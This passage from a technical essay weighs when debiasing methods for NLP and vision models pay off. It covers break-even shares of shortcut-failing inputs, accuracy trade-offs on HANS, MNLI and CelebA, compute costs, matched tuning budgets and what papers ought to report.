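With BERT and reweighting, the break-even share is 0.70 / (0.70 + 6.79), or about 9% of inputs. If 15% of inputs resemble HANS, overall accuracy rises by 0.42 points, or about four more correct answers per thousand. If only 5% do, it falls by 0.33 points. The break-even share is much larger for the recurrent model because it loses more accuracy on the benchmark and gains less on HANS.

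A more recent result for BERT is similar. In *UNMASK*, a variant of product of experts gained 12.58 points on HANS and lost no more than 1.2 on MNLI, so the break-even share is at most 9%.

The method with the lowest break-even share isn't always the best choice. For BiDAF, product of experts is better than learned-mixin when between 30% and 37% of the inputs resemble the adversarial test. Above 37%, learned-mixin is better because its larger gain outweighs its larger loss.

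If the share s is known, the formula also gives the largest acceptable loss in accuracy, G × s / (1 − s), where G is the gain. For example, when 10% of inputs resemble HANS, a gain of 6.79 points justifies a loss of up to 0.75 points.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula treats all errors as equally costly. If an error on a challenge-type input costs m times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

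L / (L + m × G)

For BiDAF with learned-mixin, it falls from 33% to 9% if those errors are five times as harmful, and rises to 50% if they are half as harmful.

The formula also assumes that the challenge set resembles the real failures. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) notes that HANS includes examples where the overlap rule works, so the overall gain on HANS combines an improvement on the half where the rule fails with a loss on the half where it works. In Sanh and colleagues' results for product of experts, the break-even share is 33% using overall HANS accuracy but 9% using only the non-entailed half, where the rule fails.

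The lower figure is too optimistic if users also send many entailed sentences with high overlap. Product of experts gains 29.7 points on the non-entailed half of HANS and loses 17.0 on the entailed half, so it helps on such inputs only if there are fewer than about 1.7 entailed examples for each non-entailed one. In MNLI's training data, entailed examples with full overlap outnumber non-entailed ones by more than eight to one. It is therefore safer to estimate each group's share of the inputs, multiply it by that group's change in accuracy and add up the results.

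Designing a method with knowledge of the test can also make the gain look larger. Clark and colleagues designed BiDAF's bias model around how the adversarial sentences were written. Learned-mixin's break-even share is 53% with their more general bias model, and 41% with the tailored one on a milder version of the test that adds a single misleading sentence.

The break-even share also depends on random variation between runs. In Utama and colleagues' five runs of product of experts, HANS accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Increasing BERT's gain in the table by that amount lowers the break-even share from 19% to 14%, while decreasing it by the same amount raises the share to 30%.

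The share of inputs on which the shortcut fails has to come from real inputs. If the share is 15%, labelling 200 inputs would estimate it with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell it from 9%. Comparing the two models directly avoids the formula's assumptions but takes far more labels. If exactly one of the models is right on 8% of inputs, detecting an overall gain of 0.42 percentage points takes about 18,000 labelled examples.

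In many applications, the shortcut could fail on only a small share of inputs. At most 15% of the examples in Kuang and colleagues' real datasets contained the shortcut at all, and it must give the wrong answer on fewer still. But if people can benefit from fooling the model, they may seek out inputs on which the shortcut fails, and the share among past inputs will then be an underestimate.

### Why one point on the curve can mislead

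When one method is at least as accurate as another on both tests and better on one, the share doesn't matter. In Clark and colleagues' BERT results, for example, reweighting scored higher than product of experts on both MNLI (83.5% against 83.0%) and HANS (69.2% against 67.9%). Learned-mixin without the penalty also scored higher than standard training on both, but its lead on MNLI was 0.05 points, or about five examples.

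Such a ranking may not hold on another task. On SQuAD with the tailored bias model, the same reweighting was slightly worse than standard training on both tests. *UNMASK* found that the rankings reversed between MNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while product of experts, which had done well on HANS, reached 66.0%.

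Even on one dataset, a model can produce many pairs of scores besides the published one. Seo and Han multiply a trained model's output for each class by a constant, then pick the class with the highest result. Raising the constant for a rare class makes the model choose it more often. They find the constants using validation data with group labels, which takes a few seconds and requires no retraining.

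The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with the constants chosen to maximise it. Coverage is the area under the curve of worst-group against average accuracy, so it summarises all the available trade-offs between the two.

| Method | Before scaling | After scaling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 34.5% | 82.8% | 83.0 |
| LfF | 55.6% | 78.7% | 74.1 |
| JTT | 75.1% | 82.9% | 77.3 |
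| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 87.3 |

JTT seems to have a large advantage over standard training before scaling, but scaling removes it. Much of JTT's gain came from predicting the rare class more often, which doesn't require a second model. Group DRO keeps its lead after scaling. Scaling helps standard training less on Waterbirds, where it raises worst-group accuracy from 76.3% to 81.6%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy there is 89.1% after scaling.

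Coverage also has a drawback, because it counts trade-offs that no user would accept. A user who can accept losing at most one point of average accuracy needs only the part of the curve near that limit.

### What the same compute could buy

Training uses compute once, while a change in accuracy affects every prediction. At a share of 15%, BERT with reweighting gives about 4,200 more right answers per million predictions. A full-size bias model takes compute equal to 5.1 million forward passes, which is about 1,200 passes for each additional right answer over a million predictions, and about 12 over 100 million. Clark and colleagues' bias model was a small linear classifier, so it needed far less compute. Below the break-even share, though, reweighting causes a net increase in errors, which grows with the number of predictions.

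A larger standard model uses more compute for every prediction. Judging by layer size, RoBERTa-large needs about 3.5 times as much as BERT-base. After about two million predictions, the total extra compute exceeds the compute for the full-size bias model, even without counting RoBERTa-large's longer training. The larger model may still be the better choice, since it raised accuracy on new question-answering datasets far more than debiasing did in Mikula and colleagues' experiments.

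Using a larger model doesn't always help, however. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 public models that take images and text. In controlled comparisons on UrbanCars, a test with several shortcuts at once, worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on average for larger models. Curating the training data raised worst-group accuracy by up to 25% over unfiltered datasets of the same size.

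The benefit of a larger model can also depend on how the data are balanced. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), larger models had lower average and worst-group error when trained on a subset with equal groups, but higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting. On CelebA, a large model trained on the balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small model trained with reweighting, and their average errors were almost the same.

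Better training data can also compete with debiased training on text. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports gains of up to 13.3 points on HANS from training on generated versions of MNLI, more than most debiasing methods achieve, though RoBERTa-large gained 2.9 points. McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data but withheld some sentence types. The models did well on some of the withheld types but still used the shortcut on others.

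The budget could instead go towards tuning standard training. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pre-trained weights had the clearest effects on accuracy and on gaps between groups. Batch size, weight decay and model depth mattered less, so they can be tuned last.

### Comparisons with matched budgets

Comparisons that give every method the same total compute are hard to find. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) come close in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each of four datasets (CelebA, Waterbirds, MNLI and CivilComments) and ran every combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets, with settings chosen by either worst-group or average validation accuracy. Only choosing by worst-group accuracy requires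 group labels in the validation data.

| Method | Group labels in training | Minutes per epoch | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 39 | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | no | 74 | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting to balance classes | no | 39 | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Deleting examples to balance classes | no | 19 | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting to balance groups | yes | 33 | 78.4% | 61.2% |
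| Deleting examples to balance groups | yes | 5 | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | yes | 39 | 80.5% | 65.6% |

JTT takes almost twice as long per epoch as standard training and gains only 0.6 points. It falls behind standard training when there are no group labels for choosing settings. Those labels matter more than the choice between the two methods, since every method loses at least ten points without them. Deleting examples to balance the groups is by far the fastest method, and it comes within two points of group DRO.

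Careful tuning also raises the baseline. On CelebA, standard training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy in these experiments, compared with 34.5% in Seo and Han's experiments before scaling. The networks differed in size, but choosing settings by worst-group accuracy probably explains much of the gap. A new method would show a much larger gain over the lower figure.

Methods that try the same number of settings can still use different amounts of compute. JTT takes 1.9 times as long per epoch, so it could try only about 26 combinations in the time standard training takes to try 50. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) acknowledges that it matched the number of settings tried but not the number of training batches. He and colleagues gave debiased BERT twice as many epochs as standard BERT. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its baseline scores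 from the original papers where it can, so the methods may have had very different budgets.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, and some of its guidance applies here. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends at least testing the same number of settings for every algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that on continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement from tuning came in the first 25 to 50 of 200 trials, but the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. A search can therefore find good settings for each method before it shows which method is better.

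### What a fair report should state

A reader can apply any of these rules, or work out a break-even share, only if a paper reports enough:

- Accuracy on the original benchmark and on data where the shortcut fails, with separate figures for each group. Mathew gives accuracy, training time and agreement with the bias model, but no accuracy on a challenge set, so nobody can calculate a break-even share from the results.
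- The number of random seeds and the variation between them on every test. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does this for both average and worst-group accuracy, using ten seeds.
- How the researchers chose the settings, and which labels they used. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method it compares relies on group labels for the final choice, including methods that don't need them in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure what those labels are worth by dividing the best worst-group accuracy in a search by that of the model chosen on average accuracy. For LfF on a task with coloured odd and even digits, the ratio was 5.3.
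- Total compute for the baseline and the debiased model, including the bias model, repeated runs and all the settings tried. Any extra compute per prediction needs a separate figure, because its total depends on how much people use the model.
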